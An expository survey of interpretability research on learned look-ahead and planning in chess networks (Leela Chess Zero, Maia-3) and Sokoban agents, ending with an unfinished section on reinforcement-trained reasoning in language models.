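A chess puzzle has one best line of play, so researchers know in advance which future moves to look for in a network's activations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for these moves in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, with search switched off.

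### One token per square

Jenner and colleagues studied T82, a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares is a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer. The network scores a move from the final activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on, called the target square. The researchers guessed that information about later moves would also be in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

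The layout also makes attention easy to inspect. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head determines how much information every square takes from every other square. A head's pattern is a 64 × 64 table, which a researcher can draw on a chessboard. By looking at these drawings, the team found 22 heads whose patterns follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves.

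### Three signs of look-ahead

In one of the test puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third move, counting both players' turns. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's arrival on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

To test this, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another:

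1. They made a second version of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They selected changes that strongly affected T82 but barely affected a much weaker network, to avoid changes that made the move bad for an obvious reason.
2. They ran T82 on both versions.
3. They ran it on the original again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered version.
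4. They measured how much less likely the network became to play the winning move.

They measured the change in log odds, which for a move with probability $p$ are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. The altered square mattered most in early layers, the third move's target in middle layers, and the first move's target in late layers. This is the order to expect if the network computes a later move and then uses it to choose the present one.

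The second line of evidence is that one attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often moves information from the third move's target square back to the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the one entry in the head's attention table that links these two squares, out of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

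The heads that follow piece movements seem to help the network work out what the third move achieves. In the example, a rook head could carry the information that a rook on h4 would attack the king. The team blocked information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that makes that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

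Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's target square from the network's activations, given the target square of the first move. It was right in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The other two experiments show that this information affects the network's choice of move.

### The puzzles behind the result

Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles down to about 22,500. They discarded any puzzle where a small network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player had to find. They also required T82, the stronger network, to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. The remaining puzzles are therefore hard for the small network, solved by T82, and nearly forced.

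This selection makes sense for finding look-ahead, but it doesn't show how often the network uses look-ahead in ordinary games. It also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first and second moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved. The effects were generally much weaker when the reply landed elsewhere, and in those puzzles the single entry in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 entries combined.

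The experiments also follow only one line of play per puzzle. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether the network compares lines, which they would call search.

### Five moves ahead, and faintly seven

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, again counting both players' turns. Patching the fifth move's target affected the first move in most groups of puzzles. Patching the seventh move's target had a small effect, and a probe found that target only slightly better than in a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

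How much a future move mattered depended on where the moves just before it had landed:

| Last three moves of the line | Effect of patching the final move's target |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| The player captures the piece with which the opponent has just replied | Weak |

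The order was the same for the third and fifth moves, and roughly the same for the seventh. L12H12 also carried information back from the fifth move and sometimes the seventh. A mechanism that responds to the same pattern at different distances is more general than a separate rule for each distance, but it still responds mainly to certain patterns. L12H12 mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in lines that did not.

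Cruz then looked for signs that the network considers alternative lines. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met the conditions, which included having two promising first moves, each with a probability of at least 30%. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, which Cruz takes as evidence that the network considers several lines.

This could happen without the network comparing lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must sum to one, so anything that lowers the score of one leading move makes the other more likely. Measuring the second move's raw score, before the network converts scores into probabilities, would avoid this problem. The experiment still shows that later moves in both lines can affect the choice, which goes beyond the single line that Jenner and colleagues studied.

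Cruz takes no position on whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules.

### Reading a move from every layer

Patching shows where information matters but not which move the network would have chosen at that point. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to read a complete set of move probabilities from every layer of T82. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps the activations normally pass through, and fed the result to the network's ordinary output stage. This requires no extra training, so the readings can't come from a probe that has itself learned to play chess.

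They then ran a tournament with each layer as a separate player. The layers are numbered 0 to 14, and the last row is the complete network.

| Moves read from | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
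| Full network | 2268 | 2237 |

More than half of the rise in tournament rating comes in the last three layers. The final layer alone adds 598 points, which gives it an expected score of about 97% against the previous layer.

The ranking of moves also changes between layers. Across ordinary positions, the rankings in the first and middle layers had almost nothing in common with the final one. In one mate-in-two puzzle, queen moves ranked highest in the earliest readings, followed by captures in the early layers, checks at layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The final output was the correct knight sacrifice. Across ordinary positions, the probabilities were about as concentrated in early layers as in late ones, so the later layers did more than raise the probability of an early favourite.

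The middle layers can contain useful information despite their low ratings, because the output stage can use only information in a form it has learned to decode. Layer 10 has a rating of 1082, but patching shows that it already holds information about the third move, and the complete network needs that information.

These results suggest that Ruoss and colleagues may well have used T82 too. They describe their Leela network as convolutional, whereas T82 is a transformer, and Leela's developers have released both kinds. But the policy networks in the two studies both solved 88.6% of the same 10,000 puzzles, and their ratings are close, at 2292 for the one in the earlier tournament and 2268 for T82. Matching scores can't prove that the two networks are the same, but if they are, Ruoss and colleagues were mistaken in calling theirs convolutional.

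### Puzzles solved and then lost

In the readings, an intermediate layer often gave the correct move when the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles. They applied the selection rules of Jenner and colleagues to find forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones and obtained 8,648, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles under the same rules. For each forgotten puzzle, they also required the full network to find the player's later moves after the correct first move was played.

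In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the top choice after the final layer's attention step. It lost that rank only in the last feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. This makes luck a less likely explanation, even though a network with many layers has many chances to pick the right move at some layer.

The researchers then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The target square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, much as before. In one forgotten mate-in-two puzzle, this cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

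So look-ahead still supported the right move when the network played a different one, but it was not always decisive. Sandmann and colleagues took the forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer ranked the correct move first. Zeroing the entry displaced that move in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other information was enough to keep it first.

The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the correct first move was a check in about three quarters of them. Almost half of the puzzles ended in checkmate. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

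When the researchers gave the network the positions after the correct move and after the move it had played, its value output was higher for the correct move in 97.0% of puzzles. Comparing these two positions, just one move ahead, would therefore have favoured the correct move in those puzzles.

### A late preference for safe moves

To find out what changed in the last layers, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves affected features of the position such as king safety. They used the hand-written formulas of Stockfish 8, which give each feature a score in hundredths of a pawn. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much that move changes feature $c$, the layer's preference is

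$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Suppose one move improves king safety by 20 and another reduces it by 30. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of +5, and one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a preference of +15. In T82, early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

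To test whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers changed it directly. They calculated which change to the activations would most affect a preference, averaged it over ordinary positions, and subtracted that average from the activations during a run. The best version reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats and was applied at layer 13, just before most of the forgetting. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

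On the separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Changes in random directions helped much less. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. But the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the change does more than restore answers that the network had already found. It makes the network play more aggressively in general, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are winning tactics.

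The preference may well help in ordinary games. The last layer adds almost 600 rating points overall, and tempting attacks often fail. The researchers did not report how well the steered network plays whole games, and it could play them worse. When Miłosz and colleagues earlier trained a Leela network on puzzles, its puzzle accuracy rose but it became weaker at chess.

The network was trained to copy MCTS rather than to solve puzzles, but that does not explain its errors on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on those puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to prefer that move. It probably learned a preference that works in common positions and applied it to rare ones where it doesn't.

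Full MCTS can correct the error, given enough simulations. But the search starts from the network's move probabilities, so it first uses extra simulations on the wrong moves. It would solve a forgotten puzzle sooner if it used the probabilities from the second-to-last layer. For puzzles the network solves, the final layer's probabilities make the search more efficient.

Finding look-ahead inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its moves, because look-ahead is one influence among several and a learned preference can outweigh it. A wrong move also doesn't prove that the network lacked the right answer. When a chess network misses a long mate, it may not have looked far enough ahead, or it may have found the mate and lost it in a later layer. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but tested the causes only in T82.

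### Separate features for candidate moves

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, from April 2026, examined BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. The researchers trained replacement layers that break its computation into features, many of which correspond to recognisable chess ideas. They collected the 100 features that most affected the probability of each of the two most likely moves in a position, then measured the overlap by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

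The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features when each move had 100. When the network was confident, the overlap was 1.63%, or about three features. The overlap was 13.7% when the same piece made both moves. Features for one move also affected each other more than they affected features for the other move.

The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning, which suggests that the network processes several candidate moves at once instead of settling on one early. But the network has to score every legal move, each from its own pair of squares, and separate features would be useful for this even if it only recognised familiar patterns. The overlap measures individual candidate moves, so it doesn't show that the network compares lines of several moves.

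A case study from the same paper resembles the forgotten puzzles. White could give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. The mate worked because a black rook did not defend h7. When the researchers took a feature that marks squares defended by the rook and copied it onto h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. The probability BT4 gave the mate therefore depended on the rook not defending h7.

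The network gave the mating move a lower probability largely because of a white pawn on g2. The pawn was irrelevant to the mate, but deleting the feature that detects it raised the move's probability to 90.6%. The researchers traced the error to the weight the network gave to defensive considerations around the pawn. This evidence of the same kind of conflict comes from a different Leela network and a different method, but one position can't show how common the conflict is.

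### Raising the skill setting

If look-ahead explains playing strength, we might expect stronger players to look further ahead. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. The version in the study has eight layers of 16 attention heads. Maia-3 takes an Elo rating as part of its input, so Litman could compare the same weights at ratings from 700 to 2500.

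Litman removed each head in turn and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total change caused by the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

The main test used forks that attack the king and queen at once. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the centre of mass 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The centre of mass moved deeper with every 100-point increase in rating.

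However, quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper. Blunders shifted by 0.21 to 0.32 layers even though they became less likely, so growing confidence in a move can't explain the shift. Litman also measured how much further a puzzle's solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. The difference was 0.154 layers for mates in one, 0.098 for mates in two and 0.115 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the later layers were extending a search, longer mates would probably have shifted more.

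Another explanation, suggested by the individual heads, is that the network relies more on specialised detectors at higher rating settings. A head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating, but two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest. The layer 5 head follows the way a knight moves and seems to respond to squares from which a knight could attack two valuable pieces.

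Litman notes that planning depth also grows with expertise in human players, but depth in layers is different from depth in moves. Maia-3 also learned to predict human moves, so its later layers may be modelling how stronger people play. The study gives little support to the idea that stronger chess settings work by looking further ahead. It doesn't contradict the evidence from Leela, a different network trained for a different purpose.

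### Internal search or familiar sequences

Two explanations fit the results from Leela. The network may carry out a shallow search, in which it represents a few continuations, works out where each leads and uses the outcomes to score the first moves. Or it may have learned many short sequences, such as a sacrifice followed by a capture and a mate, and recognise when one of them fits the position.

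Some evidence supports the search explanation. The heads that follow piece movements are general-purpose, and Leela appears to use them to compute what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached. L12H12 does something similar for the third, fifth and seventh moves. A network that had only memorised whole sequences would be less likely to reuse the same parts this way.

Other results are easier to explain by recognition. Look-ahead is strongest in a few patterns, especially sacrifices, and weak in others that would be just as important to a search. The opponent's replies also matter surprisingly little. Probes can find them in the activations, but patching the squares where they land has no strong direct effect when the player's own moves land on other squares. A search has to consider replies, because a move is good only if it works against the best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest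 that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much processing.

Neither explanation requires a full plan in the sense of Taufeeque and colleagues. The patching experiments show that damaging information about the third move makes the first move less likely, but they don't test whether inserting a different third move would lead the network to play it. Leela also starts again from the board after every move, so it may reach the third move through a new computation rather than by following an earlier plan.

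Changing the outcome of a line without changing its moves could separate the two explanations. The experiment with the rook and h7 did this for an immediate checkmate. A harder version would make the final square of a three-move line appear defended and measure the raw score of the first move. The score should fall for all kinds of lines, including unusual ones, if the network searches, but mainly for familiar ones if it recognises sequences.

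Changing the rules, as Cruz proposes, could provide a second test, but the network would first have to learn the new rule, because otherwise an internal search would follow the old one. Researchers could teach Leela a new knight move using only examples where it is available and matters immediately. They could then test Leela on puzzles where the new move becomes available only on the third move.

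Success on those puzzles would be strong evidence that the network builds continuations from the moves it knows, because it would never have seen the new sequences. Failure would be harder to interpret because the knight heads are spread across Leela's layers. Training on immediate moves might update only some of them, and a real internal search could still be using the old knight move in the others.

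## Looking inside Sokoban agents: a learned planning procedure

Researchers have traced only parts of Leela's look-ahead. They have come closer to tracing the whole process in a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, where they can read the planned moves and interpret the weights that build the plan.

### Why one push can lose a level

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and must push every box onto a target. The player pushes a box by walking into it but cannot pull it. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) point out that this makes many moves irreversible, so a mistake can leave the puzzle unsolvable (*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In the small level below, # is a wall, P the player, B a box, T the target and a dot an empty square.

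```
    a b c d
  # # # # # #
1 # P . . . #
2 # . B . . #
3 # . . # . #
4 # . . # T #
  # # # # # #
```

The solution is to push the box right twice from a2, walk round to d1 and push it down twice. Pushing the box down to b3 first is a mistake, but the player can undo it by walking to b4 and pushing the box back up. A second push down, to b4, loses the level because the player can't get below the box to push it up, and the wall on c4 prevents any push to the side.

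### A small agent without a search program

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on Sokoban levels with four boxes and a 10 × 10 grid, including the outer wall. The network had three layers, which it ran three times before every move, and it carried its activations from one move to the next. It learned by trial and error, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every step. It had no search program and no model of the game. In a later replication, Taufeeque and colleagues counted 1.29 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as Ruoss and colleagues' largest chess network.

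Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from limited data and perform better with more time to compute.

The agent did well on all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. Weber and colleagues' agent, which uses a learned model of the game to imagine a few moves ahead, solved 84% when Guez and colleagues trained it in the same way. With seven boxes instead of four, the new agent's success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with the 34% drop that Weber and colleagues had reported for theirs. When Guez and colleagues trained the new agent on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had trained on. The gap was 33.5% for a version with one layer, run once per move.

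To test the effect of more time, researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels.

Search still solved more of the hardest levels. A nine-layer version of the agent solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a smaller network solved 94% in ten hours. Search can also require a lot of computation on ordinary levels. Weber and colleagues found that MCTS with a nearly perfect model needed an average of 25,000 simulated steps per level to solve 87% of levels, and 100,000 to solve 95%.

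### Pacing before the first push

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of extra time again in 2024. Six extra steps raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly with more than 16. In their 2025 paper, they report the same 4.7% gain from showing the network the opening position ten times. Perhaps they confused their experiment with the original one, so six is the better-supported number.

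The extra steps helped mostly by preventing early mistakes. On levels that the agent solved only with six extra steps, without those steps it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes.

The agent also delays without being forced to. At the start of some levels, it walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles and used probes to read the planned pushes from the network's activations. At the start of a cycle, the plan matched the agent's later actions less closely than at comparable moments in other levels. The plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles, compared with 1.37 outside them.

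Two experiments support the idea that pacing gives the agent time to compute. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, which was penalized less than moving. The retrained agents replaced many of their cycles with standing still, and the total steps spent on both stayed about the same.

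Pacing may therefore be a habit that training reinforced because it led to fewer lost levels. Such a habit doesn't require the network to represent that it needs more time. A probe trained on the activations to detect whether the agent was in a cycle performed poorly.

### How the network draws a path

The probes showed that the network stores a plan, but not how it makes one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's weights to find out how. Each of the three layers stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, represent the future paths of boxes or the player.

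A path channel usually stands for one direction. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right. For the level above, the finished plan for the box would look like this:

```
    a b c d
  # # # # # #
1 # . . . . #
2 # . → → ↓ #
3 # . . # ↓ #
4 # . . # T #
  # # # # # #
```

The network builds such paths with kernels, small grids of weights that calculate the new value of a square from the old values of the squares around it. It applies the same kernels everywhere on the board. In an idealised form, the procedure would run as follows on this level:

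1. **Starting points.** Kernels that read the board put a first positive value on b2, where the box is, in both the "right" and the "down" channel. They also put one on d3 in the "down" channel, because a push down from there brings a box onto the target.
2. **Extension.** One kernel extends the "right" path forward from the box to c2 and d2, and another extends the "down" path to b3 and b4. A third works backward from the target, from d3 to d2. Weaker kernels allow a path to turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. At d2, the path from the box turns down and meets the path from the target.
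3. **Pruning.** The "down" path from the box can't continue past b4, where the network produces a negative value because of the wall. The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones, so the negative value travels back through b3 to b2 and weakens the path.
4. **Selection.** The "right" and "down" channels suppress each other on the same square. On b2 the "right" value is now stronger, so it drives the "down" value towards zero.

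The network computes the player's path from the box's path. Other channels copy each planned push to the square where the player has to stand and extend a route from the player to the box. A last group of channels selects the next move.

The real network has several channels for each direction, and many store their path one or two squares away from its true position. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others, the long-term channels, hold later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the second push until the first is over.

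Each kernel moves information only one square at a time, and the network has nine rounds of computation per move. The two ends of a long path may therefore need several moves to meet, which would explain why extra time helps.

### Testing the path channels

To check that the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had kept from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current position. The network could still react to the current position but had lost its memory of the path. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't account for the difference.

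The researchers then edited the channels to change the direction of the agent's next move. The last two rows of the table give the results for the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | How often the agent's move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels together | 88.1% |
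| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Activations that a probe links to box pushes | 82.5% |
| Activations that a probe links to player moves | 20.7% |

The first two rows provide little information about planning, because those channels only pass on a move the network has already chosen. The player's path channels score lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had mixed the true plan with channels that merely correlate with it. The evidence for this is good for the player's moves but weak for the boxes, where the two methods' margins of error overlap.

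All these scores are generous because an edit counted as successful if any of the alternative directions worked. When the researchers tested each direction separately in 2024, edits using the box probe succeeded 49.3% of the time. Edits often failed to make the agent push a box where it would be trapped against a wall.

Changing one move is also easier than changing a whole route. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own Sokoban agent of the same design and tested whether they could change its route. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, then edited the activations so that the short route was marked as unused and the long route began with an arrow. Depending on the layer they edited, the player walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%.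 Editing the activations in random directions worked at most about a third of the time.

These levels were simple and handmade, and the researchers repeated part of the edit at every step. Without that repetition, the agent can return to its own plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent usually worked out a better route once they stopped forcing a poor one on it. The stored plan therefore guides the agent's moves, but the network keeps revising the plan during the level.

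The researchers tested the pruning step separately. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing back from the target ran into a wall, and the network dropped it and found another. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and extended it through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, wherever a planned move suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as suppressing rival directions.

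### The dispute over the word "search"

The two research groups disagreed about what to call this process. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. They watched routes grow from boxes and targets at the same time, and saw the agent abandon a blocked route or assign boxes to different targets. They say the process resembles a parallel search from both ends. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans came from examples, not from a mechanism found in the network.

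Taufeeque and colleagues define search more narrowly, as choosing between competing plans by their predicted value. In 2024, they saw the network's plan change over time but found no sign that it held two plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them. Probes could recover the network's estimate of its total future reward, but no separate values for different plans. The number of extra steps the network needed on a level also had little relation to the number of positions that A\*, a standard search program, had to examine. They had low confidence in this negative finding because the network might search in a way that their tests would miss.

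The mechanism found in 2025 settles part of this, because the network does hold competing routes at the same time and has connections that select one. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the channels, and the one represented slightly more strongly soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The mechanism may also explain the result with A\*. A network that extends all its routes in parallel needs more time for longer paths, but not necessarily for more alternatives.

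It is less clear that the network chooses a route based on its predicted value. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two routes to the target, 13 and 7 squares long. They edited the network's memory so that it already contained all but the last two squares of each route, and the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The choice depended on how soon and how strongly a path connected, even though the training reward penalised every extra step. The shorter route normally connects first, so the network usually takes it without measuring the length of either.

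The Sokoban network falls between the two programs in the earlier maze example, the one that closes dead ends and the one that searches. It removes dead ends, but it can also choose between open routes by which one reaches the goal first, without counting moves. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, works similarly. It explores outward from the start one step at a time and accepts the first route that reaches the goal. Computer scientists call this a search even though it never gives a route a value, and by that usage the network searches for box paths. Under the stricter definition, whether the network searches depends on whether the strength of a path counts as a rough estimate of its value.

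Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) argue that it does. They compare the path channels to a value function, since targets add positive values, obstacles add negative ones, and both spread along the paths. They also present the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer that arises through training.

That claim goes further than the evidence, which mostly concerns the route of a single box. A full Sokoban plan must also specify which box goes to which target and in what order, and a bad order can lose the level even if every route is sound. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to a second and then returns to the first, and the researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to switch. Moving the player by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent kept trying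 to put two boxes on the same target, a plan that a system comparing complete plans by their outcomes should have rejected. The network seems to have a good procedure for finding routes, but there is no evidence yet that it compares complete solutions.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and found similar path channels and extension kernels in all of them, so the procedure is not an accident of one training run. Most also had the pattern of mutual suppression, which appeared in the main network after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps. These networks all share a design in which each part of the memory corresponds to a square of the board, which makes paths easy to draw. In 2024, the researchers also found a stored plan in a network without memory. This network improved its plan from layer to layer within a single pass, but they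 did not work out how.

### Larger boards

The complete agent can't play on a board of any other size, because its output layer has separate weights for every square of the 10 × 10 grid. The layers that build the plan don't have this limit, since their kernels work the same way on every square.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the output layer with a much simpler one, which reads the next move from each square and combines the readings. On medium levels of the original size, it chose the same move as the old output layer 77.9% of the time. With this replacement, and no further training of the layers that plan, the network solved a 13 × 17 level. The researchers also tried it on a large collection of published puzzles:

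| Size of the level | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| No side longer than 10 squares | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Larger puzzles also tend to be harder in other ways, and many have more than four boxes, so the fall in the success rate can't be attributed to size alone. Long winding corridors are a cleaner test because they require a long path but hardly any choice. The network solved these levels up to 15 × 15 and failed on every larger one, however many extra steps it had.

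The 2025 study found the reason. The values in the path channels fade as a path gets longer, and after 10 to 15 squares there is too little left to extend. If each extension passes on a fraction $g$ of the value before it, a path that starts with value $a_0$ has, after $n$ squares, the value

$$a_n = a_0\, g^{\,n}$$

With $g = 0.9$, for example, 48% of the value is left after 7 squares but only 4% after 30. Training did not correct this, because the area inside the walls was never larger than 8 × 8.

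To remedy this, the researchers multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by a constant, which worked better than strengthening only the kernels of the path channels. With the stronger weights, the network solved winding levels up to 25 × 25. It also solved the level with the blocked path at 40 × 40, whereas the unaltered network could solve that level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30.

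The paper is inconsistent about the constant. The main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solved the 40 × 40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on that level, unable to drop a wrong path. The appendix is more detailed and probably correct. The formula also suggests why too large a factor could do harm. In the example, multiplying $g$ by 1.2 gives 1.08, just enough to sustain a path, while 1.4 gives 1.26, which strengthens wrong paths so fast that negative values may be unable to remove them.

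So the agent had learned a procedure that works on much larger boards than the full agent could play on. A purely behavioural test would have missed this, because the full agent can't accept a larger board as input. The failure came first from the output layer and then from the strength of a few weights. Neither has much to do with whether the network had learned how boxes move. Failure on a new task is weak evidence that a network lacks the relevant knowledge, unless the test also shows which part failed.

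But the agent could not use this knowledge on larger boards until people who understood the network changed it. On an ability-based account of understanding, the original agent lacked this skill, and the altered agent is a different system. Even the altered agent's skill is limited, since its paths fade again on still larger levels.

All of these tests also kept the rules of Sokoban. The extension kernels contain part of a model of the game, including that a box pushed right moves one square right. If boxes slid until they hit something, the same kernels would presumably still draw connected paths from boxes to targets, but many of the planned pushes would send boxes past the squares where they need to turn.

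## Reinforcement-trained reasoning: does training in one domain help in others?

The Sokoban network keeps its candidate routes in its activations, but a language model can also write candidate solutions as text and use that text in later steps. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained many language models to do this through reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems. Researchers disagree about whether the training creates new abilities or makes better use of existing ones, and about how much of the gain carries over to other subjects.

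### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers repeats three steps:

1. The model samples several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution counts as +0.75 and each incorrect one as −0.25, before rescaling. If all 16 are incorrect, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can therefore reinforce only solutions that the model sometimes produces, though practice on easier problems may help it start solving harder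 ones.

The main alternative is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, often from a stronger model. These solutions can contain methods the model would never have tried. But the model also has to copy the teacher's wording and habits, which may disturb unrelated skills.

Reinforcement training rewards only the answer, so the model can reach it by searching in text. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers with a sum of 17 and a product of 60. The model may write that 10 times 7 is 70, 11 times 6 is 66, and 12 times 5 is 60. It has then generated candidates, evaluated them and selected one, which meets Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search if the answer depends on the text.

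### Mathematics training and other tasks

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that do well in mathematics. Many had gained little in other subjects or had become worse at them. Models trained by reinforcement kept their other skills better than models trained by imitation. To compare the two methods directly, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics problems. In the imitation training, the model learned from solutions produced by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

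| Version of the model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
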